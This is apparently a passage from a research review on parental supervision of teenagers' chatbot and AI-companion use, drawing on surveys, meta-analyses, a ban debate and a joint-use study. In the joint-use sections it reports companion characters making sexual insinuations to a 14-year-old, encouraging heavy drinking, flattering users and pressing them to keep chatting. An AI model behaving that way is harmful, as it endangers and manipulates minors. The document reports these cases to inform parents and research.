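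In other surveys, by contrast, parents overestimated how often teenagers used AI for companionship. Common Sense Media (2026) found this among families in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, where parents also underestimated the most common use, searching for information. The Lisbon Council's *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use (2026)* reports that 56% of teenagers used AI to search for information, but only 39% of parents thought they did. In the United States, according to the education newsletter ClassCloud, 23% of parents thought children mainly used AI for companionship, compared with 8% of teenagers who said they did.

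Parents can overestimate teenagers' use of AI for companionship and still miss their use of it for emotional support. A father who has read news stories about Character.AI may picture a teenager with an AI girlfriend. His own daughter may ask ChatGPT how to make up with a friend, and neither of them would call that companionship. The American question was also about the main use of AI, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot once a month may use it for homework every day. Teenagers may be reluctant to admit to an AI relationship in a survey, which would make parents' estimates look more exaggerated than they are.

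An earlier study avoids some of the bias in the Reddit posts because the parents in it did not come forward after a crisis. *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (Yu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 parents and seven teenagers and on Reddit posts by teenagers. The parents assumed that children used AI mainly to learn or experiment, and many did not realise that teenagers also treated chatbots as friends or confidants. The parents worried about data collection, false information and inappropriate content, while the teenagers were more worried about becoming addicted to virtual relationships. All the parents had used generative AI themselves, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't fully explain what they missed. But the interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the news coverage of AI companions.

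### Single events and patterns over time

Parents may misjudge a chat even when it is in front of them. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and experts real Character.AI conversations donated by 11 young people aged 13 to 21. The main study included eight parents and 13 experts, who had a degree or work experience in developmental psychology. Each participant read up to four excerpts and commented aloud on what seemed helpful or worrying.

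Parents tended to judge a conversation by single events, and one mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange was often enough for them to rate it as high risk. Experts asked whether the subject kept coming back, whether it was getting worse and how much time the young person spent on it. They saw time spent as the clearest early sign of trouble, especially when several hours a day cut into school, family and hobbies.

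The two groups also disagreed about when a company should contact parents. Experts generally wanted contact only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted to know about even the most minor conversation. A threshold that low would add to the false alarms parents already receive.

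The division was not absolute. One expert thought a chatbot should report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would. Another would offer a helpline number after a passing remark and tell the parents only if the remarks became a pattern. The study's design may also have exaggerated the difference. An excerpt shows only a moment, so readers without clinical training had little besides single events to judge by, although the researchers linked to the full conversations. Yu and colleagues also counted parents who were also experts as experts, and did not interview teenagers about the excerpts.

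Parents who read their children's logs one chat at a time could easily miss a slow change. Suppose a boy complains to a chatbot about a friend every night for two months and gradually stops seeing that friend. His mother could learn more from noticing that the friend no longer visits than from reading one chat each Sunday.

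## Restriction: time limits, blocked apps and house rules

Parents who can't rely on noticing trouble in a child's chats can limit the chats instead. Six of the twelve families that Zhang and colleagues interviewed did this with ChatGPT. If the child obeys, a rule also covers conversations the parent would never have found out about.

### Limits on time, place, content and access

*Smartphone Ownership, Minors' Well-being, and Parental Mediation Strategies* divides restrictive mediation into limits on how much and when a child may use a medium (access restriction) and limits on what the child may see (content restriction). For chatbots, a division into four kinds of limit is more useful, because each kind protects against different harms and only some let a parent see anything about the child's use.

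A time limit might allow half an hour a day, or nothing after nine. It can reduce compulsive use and protect sleep, but it does not affect what a child does during the permitted time, and sexual role-play may take only ten minutes. It creates ambient visibility only if the permitted hours happen, or are chosen, to fall when a parent is nearby. A mother who allows chatbots from six to eight because she is in the kitchen then has made her child's use visible. Quiet hours that only lock an account overnight do not do this.

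A limit on place, such as "only in the living room", is the one that aims at visibility directly, provided somebody is at home.

A content limit covers what a child may discuss with an AI. A father might allow homework but not romance. He can't tell from across the room whether his son is following the rule, so he has to rely on the boy's honesty, the company's filters or the chat log.

Access limits control whether a child may use a chatbot at all. Blocking an app leaves a parent nothing to see, and may reduce visibility if the child turns to a friend's phone. If the child has to ask permission each time, however, the parent learns that a chat is about to start and may hear why.

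Parents relax these limits as children grow up. *A Factorial Validation of Parental Mediation Strategies with Regard to Internet Use* questioned children, mothers and fathers, and found that the child's age was the most consistent predictor of how much parents intervened. Restrictions on access and on online interaction declined most clearly with age.

### A British survey of teenagers and parents

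Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper (2008), in *Parental Mediation of Children's Internet Use*, analysed a national survey of 1,511 British children and 906 parents, looking at the risks that 12- to 17-year-olds met online. They compared four things parents did:

- restricting interaction with other people, such as chat rooms, email and instant messaging
- installing filters or monitoring software
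- checking afterwards which sites or emails the child had opened
- "active co-use", which combined talking about the internet with watching the screen and staying nearby

Parents preferred active co-use and rules about interaction to software. But only the restrictions on interaction went with less risk.

The survey found no benefit from active co-use, which is relevant to ambient visibility because active co-use included staying in the room. A parent might stay nearby because the child has already had trouble online, which would hide any benefit, and the scale doesn't separate sitting near a child from talking to one. Still, the survey doesn't support the advice to keep children's internet use in the family room.

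Restricting interaction probably worked because it kept children out of situations where harm could happen. A child who never enters a chat room can't meet a stranger there. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be to bar a child from AI companions rather than allow them for 30 minutes. A ban would also remove whatever the child would have gained. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* describes this as a paradox in the research on internet use: restriction reduces risks but also holds back skills and opportunities, while encouragement increases all three.

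Later studies of social networks agree only in part. *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* lists two that found children under more restriction were less likely to bully others online, one that found no link with bullying others or being bullied, and another that found no link with being bullied. One study found that children under more restriction had more contact with strangers, perhaps because their parents had restricted them in response to that contact.

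### What the meta-analyses find

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?* (Collier, Coyne and colleagues, 2016) pooled 57 studies, and *Reducing Harm From Media* (Chen and Shi, 2019) pooled 52, with 74,159 participants. Tan and colleagues (2025) combined 88 studies of what they call digital wellbeing. *Parental Internet-Specific Rules and the Onset of Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use* (Geurts, 2025) cites two more meta-analyses on problematic use, meaning use with signs of addiction.

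The numbers in the table are correlations, where a minus sign means less of the outcome. The other entries give only a direction or a ranking.

| Meta-analysis and outcome | Restriction | Active mediation | Co-use | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues: media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour | −0.06 overall | No significant link overall; aggression −0.08, sexual behaviour −0.06, substance use −0.11 | +0.09 overall | – |
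| Chen and Shi: time spent on media | More effective than active mediation | Less effective than restriction | – | Effects weaken in adolescence |
| Chen and Shi: risks such as cyberbullying and sexual content | Less effective than the other two | More effective than restriction | More effective than restriction | Effects weaken in adolescence |
| Tan and colleagues: positive digital wellbeing | Weaker link | Strongest link | Weaker link | No difference by age |
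| Tan and colleagues: negative digital wellbeing | – | – | Most protective | – |
| First meta-analysis cited by Geurts: problematic media use | Depends on age | – | – | Restriction goes with less problematic use in children, but not in adolescents |
| Second meta-analysis cited by Geurts: problematic internet use | Depends on age | – | – | Restriction goes with more problematic use in older adolescents |

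These effects are small. If half the children in a sample have strict parents and half the children have a problem with media, a correlation of −0.06 means that 47% of the children with strict parents have the problem, compared with 53% of the others.

The positive figure for co-use reflects time spent on television and online games, which rose with co-use, according to Lukavská, Vacek and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Parental Behavior towards Children's Use of Media and Screen-Devices*. Families who watch together watch more, which is hardly harmful in itself. Lukavská and colleagues also note that Collier's team found no effect of restriction on internet use or gaming, though only eight of the studies covered these.

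Tan and colleagues' results need similar caution because their categories of "positive" mediation, "negative" mediation and co-use probably match talk and restriction only roughly. The finding that age made no difference comes from *Meta-Analysis of the Associations between Digital Parenting and Children's Positive Digital Well-being* (2026), which appears to use the same 88 studies. That finding concerns good outcomes such as skills, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the link between restriction and addiction-like use varies with age.

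Chen and Shi found that restriction was better at reducing hours of use, while talk and shared use were better at reducing risks. For chatbots, this is the most useful result in the table. A time limit suits a girl who chats until 2 am, but if she is taking bad medical advice from a chatbot, five minutes a day may be enough to harm her.

Even for compulsive use, the evidence for restriction is mixed. Lukavská and colleagues describe a 2019 review in which six studies linked restriction to less problematic internet use, three found no link and three linked it to more. For problematic gaming, three studies fell into each group. Active mediation had slightly better results for internet use, with six studies linking it to less problematic use, four finding no link and one linking it to more.

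### A Dutch study of when problems begin

The findings may be inconsistent partly because most studies mix children who already have a problem with children who don't. A rule might prevent a habit but do little once the habit has formed. Geurts tested prevention separately by following only adolescents who had no problem at the start.

The study used four surveys, six months apart, between April 2020 and January 2022. At the first, each of the 315 adolescents reported at most one of nine symptoms of addiction to social media, such as being unable to think of anything else. They were 9 to 19 years old, 13.4 on average. Geurts counted an onset when an adolescent reported two or more symptoms at any later survey.

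The adolescents also rated eight things their parents might allow. Four were using the internet for as long as they liked, for more than three hours, before finishing homework, and in the hour before sleep. The other four were taking a phone or tablet to the bedroom at night, and keeping it at hand during homework, dinner or a conversation with parents. Geurts averaged the eight answers into one strictness score.

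Across the whole group, strictness made no difference. The odds ratio was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.54. But the result varied with age:

| Age at the first survey | Stricter rules went with |
|---|---|
| Under 12.3 | Lower risk of onset |
| 12.3 to 15.7 | No significant difference |
| Over 15.7 | Higher risk of onset |

Rules one standard deviation stricter (0.89 points on the five-point scale) multiplied the odds of onset by about 0.57 at age 12.3 and by about 1.81 at age 15.7. If a third of adolescents would otherwise develop symptoms, as in the whole sample, the share with these stricter rules would be about 22% at the younger age and 48% at the older one.

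Geurts attributes the reversal to reactance, the urge to do something because someone else has forbidden it. Older adolescents want more independence and may see the rules as illegitimate. They also spend more time away from their parents, so they have more chances to break the rules. A study Geurts cites found that more rules about internet time were associated with a worse parent-child relationship between the ages of about 14½ and 17.

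The study can't show whether keeping phones out of bedrooms helps. A family that was as strict as possible on the other seven items but let the child take a phone to bed every night would still score 4.5 out of 5. The bedroom item is also a weak measure of ambient visibility, because it concerns the hours when parents are asleep.

The age result needs replication. About 38% of the adolescents had no follow-up data, so the analysis rested on 65 onsets spread across a ten-year age range. Adolescents with looser rules were more likely to drop out. The families were also better educated than average, and the surveys took place during the pandemic, when teenagers were at home far more than usual.

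Another weakness is that the model assumes the effect of rules changes with age along a straight line. Based on Geurts's figures, the effect changes from protective to harmful at about age 14. A strong benefit among 10-year-olds would tilt the whole line and could therefore help produce an apparent harm at 17, even if rules had no effect at that age. Strict rules were also unusual among the older adolescents (age and strictness correlated at −0.66). The few parents who still imposed them may have had reasons that the survey did not record, such as a child struggling at school.

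However, Geurts registered the analysis in advance, and the difference by age held after correcting for 15 tests. It also fits the two meta-analyses of problematic use. It is therefore fairly believable that rules help more at 11 than at 16, but the exact ages and the claim that rules do harm after 15.7 are not as well supported. The study did not cover chatbots.

### Rules set in advance and restrictions after the event

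The rule "no phone after nine" and the order "give me that phone, you've been on it for hours" are both restriction, but a child can plan around only the first. Lukavská and colleagues criticize most questionnaires for not separating the two. They treat a clear rule about screen time as good practice, and an order to stop at once because the parent feels it has gone on too long as a bad form of restriction.

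*Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, a systematic review, likewise describes restriction as having a "dual influence". It links rule-setting to less problematic use, though this doesn't prove that rules prevent such use. In *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices and Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use*, Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024) followed 1,928 Dutch adolescents over three yearly surveys and measured rule-setting and reactive restrictions separately. When an adolescent reported more rules than before, symptoms did not change over the following year, but rules became fewer when symptoms rose.

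The second result is the opposite of what we would expect if worried parents tightened the rules. Some parents may give up after months of arguing. If so, surveys taken at a single point in time will make rules look more protective than they are, because the children with the worst problems will have parents who have stopped setting rules. The result also suggests that families will find a rule hard to keep up once a teenager is attached to a companion.

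### Rules combined with conversation

Rules may work better when parents explain them. Mayen and Camerini (2025), in *Exploring parental mediation trajectories and their associations with mental health and autonomy*, looked at combinations instead of single strategies. They followed 717 adolescents in Italian-speaking Switzerland from an average age of 13.5 to 16.1, asking at three points how often their parents did 19 things, including limiting use, talking about it and glancing at the screen. A statistical model then sorted the adolescents into groups with similar answers:

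| Group | Parents' approach | Share at 13.5 | Share at 16.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing and engaged | Many rules, much talk, close supervision | 16% | 15% |
| Moderate | Some of each | 40% | 40% |
| Hands-off | Little of anything | 44% | 46% |

The groups did not differ in overall mental health at 16. Adolescents in the enforcing and engaged group felt more autonomous than those in the moderate group, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. Mayen and Camerini had predicted that stricter parents would have less autonomous children. They suggest that clear boundaries give adolescents a framework for making their own choices, or that teenagers take so much involvement as a sign that their parents care.

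This is encouraging for parents who want rules, but weak evidence that conversation makes rules work. Mayen and Camerini measured autonomy and mental health only at the last survey, so they can't say which came first. Group membership and a control for flattering answers together explained just 2% of the differences in autonomy. The enforcing and engaged group also reported more trouble paying attention, perhaps because parents supervise inattentive children more closely.

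More importantly, no Swiss group had many rules and little talk, so families who had both could not be compared with families who mostly had rules. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* had the same problem with data on nearly 10,000 adolescents. Rules and supportive talk tended to occur together (a correlation of 0.40), and no restriction-only group appeared. Adolescents whose parents did little of either were less satisfied with life (3.26 on a four-point scale) than those with moderately or highly involved parents (3.43 and 3.47). Most of the difference was between low and moderate involvement, so these results give a parent with a few rules and occasional conversations no strong reason to double both.

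A Spanish survey of 4,371 students, described in the same paper, found that about a quarter had parents who relied more on technical controls than on talk. However, screen time was lowest among students whose parents scored high on every measure. In an earlier Dutch study that Geurts cites, limits set by warm parents who supported their children's independence predicted fewer later symptoms of problematic use than limits set by less warm and supportive parents.

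Geurts's own 2025 study did not confirm this. Neither a warm parenting style nor involving the adolescent in setting the rules changed how well the rules worked. But nearly all the parents in that sample were warm, and the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a small effect. Explaining a rule about chatbots takes a parent little effort, and *How parental mediation relates to digital device use* links talk and shared use to better interaction between parent and child. But the evidence does not show that a rule fails without an explanation.

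### Barring minors from AI companions

The most complete restriction is to keep minors off AI companions. Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use them. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose group tested companion apps with the organisation in 2025, has argued that children should stay away from them until companies build stronger safeguards. In October 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would require companies to check users' ages and bar minors from companions.

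The argument is that an AI companion that tells a lonely 14-year-old it missed him is working as designed, whereas a child who finds pornography through a search engine has usually come across it by accident or gone looking for it. Time limits reduce the 14-year-old's exposure to the companion's behavior but don't change it, and content limits can't remove that behavior without removing the companion.

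Parents would also find such a relationship hard to supervise, because it may look harmless from across a room and is unlikely to trigger an alert. A ban that companies enforce doesn't depend on a parent's time or technical skill. It would also apply to a child's friends, so no teenager would be the only one restricted. That might cause less resentment than a family rule, though nobody has tested this.

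The main objection is that some teenagers would lose support they can't get elsewhere. Berkane and colleagues studied Reddit posts by teenagers, many of whom valued that support. A gay teenager with hostile parents, or a teenager waiting months for a therapist, may have no one to talk to at 11 pm.

Advocates of a ban can reply that feeling supported is not the same as getting better, and that lonely teenagers are the ones Radesky and colleagues expect to become dependent. Both points are fair, so lonely teenagers may have both the most to lose and the most to gain from a ban. No good study of minors shows which effect is larger.

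Teenagers can also take personal problems to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which weakens both sides of the argument. A law that barred minors only from apps sold as companions would leave most of this support, and much of the risk, in place. A law that covered every chatbot able to act as a companion would also take away homework help. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, gave a similar reason for vetoing a state bill on children's chatbots in October 2025, saying that its broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors' use.

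A narrower ban, covering only sexual and romantic role-play, would avoid part of this conflict. Teenagers could still talk about a bad day, and few people defend sexual role-play with a 13-year-old as a form of emotional support. The narrower ban would do less to prevent attachment, which can form without romance.

Parents have good reason to refuse AI companions outright for children under about 12. Rules seem to work best at that age, and younger children are less likely to take personal problems to AI. The case for a ban is weaker at 16, because it may be hard to enforce and may backfire. It is weakest for a teenager who already depends on a companion and would lose it overnight. After Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, some users looked for substitutes. A teenager whose parent deletes the app may do the same unless somebody offers the company it provided.

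## Talking about chatbots and using them together

A parent who deletes a child's AI companion will struggle to offer a good alternative without knowing what the child got from it. The most direct way to find out is to ask the child. They can also try the chatbot together, which shows the parent how it behaves and gives them both something to talk about.

Parents can learn things by talking with a child about chatbots, or by using them together, that they would miss by only being nearby. For example, a mother answering emails across the room may not find out why her 14-year-old likes arguing with an Albert Einstein character, but she could ask him at breakfast or sit down and argue with it too.

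| Practice | What the parent can learn | What the parent can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Anything the child is willing to tell, including about use at night or at school | Whatever the child leaves out |
| Joint use | How the chatbot behaves and how the child handles it | Chats the child would not have in front of a parent |
| Being nearby | That the child is using a chatbot, and for how long | Usually the words |

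Research on older media does not always separate these three approaches. In studies that do, talking with children about media is associated with slightly lower risk on some measures, while the results for using media together are mixed.

### How often families talk about AI

*What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that just over half of American parents of teenagers ever talk with them about chatbots, and about four in ten never have. The figure was much lower in *What Parents Can See* (Liu, Wang and Yip, 2026), where only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use over six months.

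Both figures could be right. If a parent asked once, a year ago, what ChatGPT was, that would count as having talked in the Pew survey but not in the other study.

In the Pew survey, 56% of parents in higher-income households had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% of those in households earning less than $30,000. But three in ten of these lower-income parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 18% of all parents. Some of the teenagers whose parents accept this use may therefore be among the least likely to have talked with them about chatbots.

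In *What Parents Can See*, 32% of the parents' Reddit posts described talking with the child, mostly about sexual content. The few that described using a chatbot together involved young children, one of them nearly four. Joint use was more common among the families that Zhang and colleagues interviewed, who already shared a ChatGPT account.

### Giving reasons and hearing the child's view

Whether a conversation helps may depend on how the parent conducts it. An autonomy-supportive parent gives reasons and takes the child's view seriously, while a parent who lectures announces a conclusion that the child cannot change.

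A father might tell his daughter, "You're addicted to that thing." Or he might say, "I worry when you're up at two, because you're exhausted at school. What do you get from it at that hour?" He can listen to her answer and still insist that the phone stay downstairs.

Parents on Reddit described both approaches. One told a daughter that her thoughts were normal but that using AI in this way might not be right for her age. Another was trying to maintain "a guilt-free environment". Fewer were confrontational, including parents who had told their daughter she was addicted.

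*Developing Digital Self-Regulation in Adolescence*, a theoretical paper, describes how such a conversation can continue over months. The parent and teenager agree on phone-free homework times, the parent explains that the aim is to protect attention, and the teenager gradually takes a larger role in changing the rule. For chatbots, they might agree that the teenager writes a first draft before asking ChatGPT for help, and revise the rule together after a term.

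Most questionnaires measure how often parents talk about media, but not how they do it. In *Developing and validating the Perceived Parental Media Mediation Scale*, Valkenburg, Piotrowski and colleagues (2013) asked adolescents both how often their parents restricted or discussed media and whether the parents did so in an autonomy-supportive, controlling or inconsistent way. Answers from 761 children aged 10 to 14 confirmed that the questionnaire could distinguish these styles.

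CcaM, the Dutch research group behind the scale, reports less family conflict and more helpful behaviour among teenagers whose parents restricted media in an autonomy-supportive way. This supports explaining a rule, but it doesn't show that a conversation without a rule would have the same effect. Agreeable children are also easier to reason with, so the parents' style may partly be a response to how their children already behaved.

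The evidence on conversation is mixed. In one study of older media, autonomy-supportive talk strengthened the link between seeing helpful behaviour in the media and behaving helpfully, but it did not affect the link between antisocial content and antisocial behaviour. If chatbots work similarly, a good conversation might help a girl get more out of a language-practice bot but do little to protect her from one that starts sexual role-play. A ban might work better for the role-play bot.

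Other forms of supervision may also affect how a child interprets a parent's questions. *Autonomy vs. control* (2022), a survey of 356 American parent-child pairs, found that adolescents were more likely to see their parents as controlling if the parents monitored their media use or took media away as a punishment. A boy whose mother has read his chats may be less forthcoming when she later talks with him.

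Fan and colleagues propose that discussing a chatbot's answers without judging the child leads children to be open about their use. They describe the idea as untested, and say it would count against the idea if closeness predicted openness only where punishments are mild. Children may then be deciding whether to be honest based on the punishment they expect. In that case, a parent could get most of the benefit by promising not to confiscate the phone.

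### Four weeks on Character.AI

Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI Companions Together*, provide the most detailed account of joint use with teenagers. Eleven American mothers and their teenagers, aged 13 to 15, took part for four weeks between August 2025 and January 2026. They moved from joint to independent use in stages:

1. In an introductory week, the families answered surveys and joined an hour-long video call about AI companions and their risks.
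2. Mother and teenager then chatted together with an assistant, a fictional character and a role-playing character, for at least ten minutes each. The researchers suggested challenges, such as convincing a character that it was the human and they were the chatbot.
3. The following week, each pair chose two more characters. Mother and teenager each wrote a short story about a 13-year-old discovering AI companions, and together they listed green, yellow and red flags.
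4. The teenagers reread the list and chatted with two characters on their own. They later built a character themselves. On days when they used the app, their mothers held a check-in of about five minutes, in which the teenagers shared only what they wanted to.

The researchers then interviewed each family for about an hour, mostly together but with a short separate conversation for each person.

Families had to chat with chatbots together for only 50 minutes in total (3 × 10 + 2 × 10), though they could do more. That is enough time to learn how a character behaves but much too little for attachment to develop.

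### What the parents learned

Much of what the mothers saw reassured them. When a character asked 14-year-old Harper for her Instagram handle, she immediately made one up. When another mocked her taste in music, she tried to correct it, then started a new chat. Ella, also 14, recognised that an "ex-best friend" character was trying to provoke her, something her mother said she herself would not have worked out.

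The mothers also caught things their children missed. Noah, 14, was chatting with a character called Death when it began to make sexual insinuations. He noticed that the conversation was getting strange, but only understood why when the meaning became blatant. His mother was glad that he was innocent and unsettled that he hadn't recognized the insinuations. When a character encouraged Ella to drink heavily, she took it as a joke until her mother pointed out what it had said.

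Gupta and colleagues mention Noah's earlier use of Character.AI, although their participant data list him as never having used generative AI. If he was the one teenager who had used AI companions before the study, he had not learned from that experience to recognise sexual innuendo.

A parent reading Noah's chat log afterwards could also have spotted the innuendo, but could not have told how long he took to understand it or whether he was playing along. His mother, sitting beside him, could see that he was confused and talk to him about it straight away.

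Families also learned how the product worked. Avery, 13, and her mother chose a character based on a singer they both followed, and noticed that it had invented a stepson. Ella noticed that content warnings appeared when a Jack Sparrow character talked about rum, but not when the ex-best friend character threatened violence. Building a character was especially instructive because it showed the teenagers that a few random details could produce a seemingly complete personality. Owen, 14, told his character to reply only with "zzz", but it kept talking.

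Such discoveries could reduce overtrust, since a child who has caught a chatbot inventing a stepson has a reason to doubt its medical advice. Owen thought that people who understood the technology less would be more likely to become attached to it. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, and understanding a companion may not prevent attachment, since people cry at films they know are fictional.

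### The list of flags

The researchers grouped the flags from all the families' worksheets. The main ones were:

| Flag | What families had noticed | What they planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Silly games, ideas for creative projects, useful recommendations, friendly conversation without fear of judgement | Carry on, and treat it as entertainment |
| Yellow | Wrong answers | Avoid using it for homework |
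| Yellow | Mild teasing | Change the tone or the character |
| Yellow | Feeling rude about leaving in the middle of a chat | Say "gotta go, bye!" and leave quickly |
| Yellow | Hollow reassurance about real problems | Keep chats light and avoid relying on them when vulnerable |
| Red | Sexual content, threats, insults that hurt | Stop and avoid the character |
| Red | Repeated declarations of love, questions that were too personal | End the conversation |

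The list includes things a teenager can do as well as things to avoid. For example, a 13-year-old who feels awkward about ending a chat with a talking mushroom now has a sentence to use. The list also covers some harms that parent alerts don't, such as pressure to keep chatting.

Attachment is harder to sort into green and red. Families welcomed friendly, affirming conversation and rejected repeated hearts and love messages. A companion that is kind and attentive every night without sending hearts or love messages would stay green, and a lonely teenager could still come to depend on it.

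A teenager who agrees to a list may not follow it. Maya, 13, had agreed with her mother to leave characters that were rude, but found it fun to play with them. Her mother learned this by watching her, and probably wouldn't have learned it just by talking with her about the rule.

### How a parent's presence changes what the parent sees

Lucas, 13, said of the characters that "when I was on my own, I felt like I could insult them". Asked whether his mother's presence had made the difference, he said it had. His mother had described how politely the family ended its chats, often explaining that they had to go.

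Insulting a chatbot is harmless, and this is one remark by one boy, but it points to a general problem. A parent who watches a child use a chatbot learns only how the child behaves while being watched. The same applies when the child uses it in a shared room or knows that a parent reads the logs. A child who doesn't try sexual role-play at the kitchen table may have no interest in it, or may be waiting until no one is watching.

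Some of the mothers in the study used what they saw in joint sessions to judge how their sons would use chatbots alone. Ethan's mother said she wasn't worried about his independent use because the joint weeks had given her a preview of it. Owen's mother thought she would have little to worry about if he used Character.AI alone, partly because he was so careful not to be mean. But Owen said she had gone over his replies before he sent them. Both boys may well have behaved the same way alone, but the joint sessions can't establish that.

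Joint use gives better evidence of what a child can do than of what the child usually does. Harper showed that she knew how to protect her personal details, and she probably didn't gain that skill just because a parent was present. Noah had less reason to fake confusion than to hide it, so the confusion his mother discovered was probably real. Good manners are weaker evidence because a child can more easily put them on while a parent is watching.

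With the families' consent, researchers could compare the logs from joint and independent sessions. Gupta and colleagues relied mainly on interviews, written reflections and screenshots that the families chose to share, so they couldn't measure how much behaviour changed.

### Who took part, and what the study did not measure

Sixteen families began the study and five withdrew because of the time it took, even though each family could earn up to about $140. Families without payment or reminders from a researcher might give up sooner. Ten of the remaining 11 had household incomes of at least $100,000, and most described relationships that were already open and trusting. Harper's mother thought joint exploration could be risky in families without open communication.

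All the parents in Gupta and colleagues' study were mothers. *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants*, a small study with 12 adolescents and 23 parents, found that the adolescents disclosed most to their mothers and less to their fathers. If that is typical, Gupta and colleagues may have studied the parents adolescents find easier to talk to.

Only one teenager reported having used an AI companion before, so the findings apply better to a parent introducing a 13-year-old to companions than to a parent whose 15-year-old already talks to one every night. Character.AI restricted access for under-18s partway through the study, and the researchers let families skip activities rather than work around the restriction. Google, which makes the Gemini chatbot, provided part of the funding.

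The study did not measure harm. Families described the experience in single words such as "bonding" and "connecting", and several teenagers found the app less fun alone. But there was no control group, and another shared activity, such as a month of cooking together, might have helped the relationship as much. Time together could still matter for safety, because adolescents in the small disclosure study opened up more easily when they spent time with a parent or the parent started a conversation.

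### An experiment with younger children

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few experiments to compare solo and joint use. Twenty-three children aged 5 and 6 told stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and then with both. The chatbot appeared as a red panda called Fluffo. The researchers measured activity in parts of the brain involved in working out what others are thinking, and got usable recordings from 18 children.

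Children who more strongly believed that Fluffo could see and hear had more activity in one of these areas when alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent may help some children make sense of an unfamiliar AI. But the joint session always came last, after the children had met Fluffo and practised the task, so familiarity could explain the drop. Because a researcher checked everything Fluffo said before the children heard it, the experiment can't show whether a parent's presence protects a child from a harmful reply.

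### Why joint use may not reveal emotional reliance

Berkane and colleagues argue in *What Parents Can See* that a teenager who confides in a chatbot because it seems private is unlikely to do so with a parent watching. They conclude that a parent can learn about such use only if the child chooses to describe it. This is slightly too strong, since some parents in their own data found emotional chats in a log, but it holds for joint use. A girl who talks to one character every night about her parents' divorce can open a different character when her mother sits down. Her mother would then see a genuine session without learning about the nightly conversations.

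The teenagers in Gupta and colleagues' study mostly played with the characters, spamming them with nonsense, teasing them and trying to trick them. Some families also tested "support" characters with real problems and found the comfort hollow. Neither reaction shows how a lonely teenager would respond late at night. One teenager on Reddit wrote that they told "only ChatGPT" and said nothing to their parents or friends.

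Joint use can still prepare a parent to ask about a child's own chatbot use. A father who has seen a companion chatbot flatter and agree with him can ask his daughter whether hers ever disagrees with her, which is easier to answer than "Are you too attached to it?" He can also ask what she gets from it. Berkane and colleagues argue that parents need to know this before deciding whether taking a chatbot away would do more harm than good.

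She may still say nothing, like most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Through conversation, a parent can learn about private use they will never see on a screen, but only when the child is ready to talk about it.

### Programmes for parents and families

Parents can find plenty of advice on starting such a conversation. Brookings (2026) suggests asking children aged 10 to 14 whether they talk with chatbots and what about, or having parent and child each list five recent uses of AI and compare them. Education Week describes a kit from Common Sense Media and the education organisation Day of AI, with short videos and conversation starters for families. These suggestions are sensible places to begin, but they are not evidence that such conversations protect children.

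No known trial has tested whether teaching parents or families about AI reduces harm from chatbots. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on AI in family learning, mainly reports what families thought, wanted or designed. It notes that one system meant to improve communication between children, parents and clinicians has not been shown to do so. *Building AI Literacy at Home* (2025) draws on focus groups with 13 parents and their children aged 7 to 13, and has no comparison group.

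The closest evidence on family discussion in Fan and colleagues' review is that Chinese middle-school pupils who discussed AI with their families endorsed ethical principles for AI more strongly. This doesn't show that they used AI more honestly, since a pupil can endorse a principle about honest use and still hand in an essay that ChatGPT wrote.

The pre-analysis plan for *AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial in rural China that randomly assigns 78 primary-school classes, with more than 2,500 children, to three groups. Parents in one group receive a guidebook adapted from UNICEF guidelines, those in another can ask an AI chatbot for parenting advice, and the rest receive no guidance. The trial does not test how parents should supervise children's use of chatbots, but the researchers could learn something about this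 by adding a few questions about the children's own AI use.

A trial of joint use would need to be about as large. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 17% of young chatbot users had received a reply they felt was not OK, and about a third of those had told a trusted adult the last time it happened. If a programme raised that third to a half, a trial would need about 128 children with such a reply in each group to detect the change reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). If 17% of users received one during the trial, each group would need about 750 chatbot users (128 / 0.17), or 1,500 in total.

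The comparison families should spend the same amount of time together on something unrelated to AI. Otherwise, if children in the joint-use group told their parents more, the reason might be the extra time with a parent rather than the chatbot.

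## Privacy, secrecy and evasion

Even a child who talks openly with a parent will keep some chats private. Suppose a 14-year-old tells ChatGPT about her day every evening, including the friend who ignored her at lunch. When her father asks what she is typing, she says "just stuff about school", which is true. She is using the chatbot as a diary, and most people would agree that she is entitled to that privacy.

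A 13-year-old boy has spent four months talking to an AI character he calls his girlfriend. When his mother asks who he is texting, he names a classmate. This is secrecy, because he is hiding something he believes she would want to know.

A 15-year-old knows that her mother reads her chat history on Sundays. She opens a second account for the chats that matter to her and keeps the first for homework. This is evasion, because she has acted to defeat the supervision.

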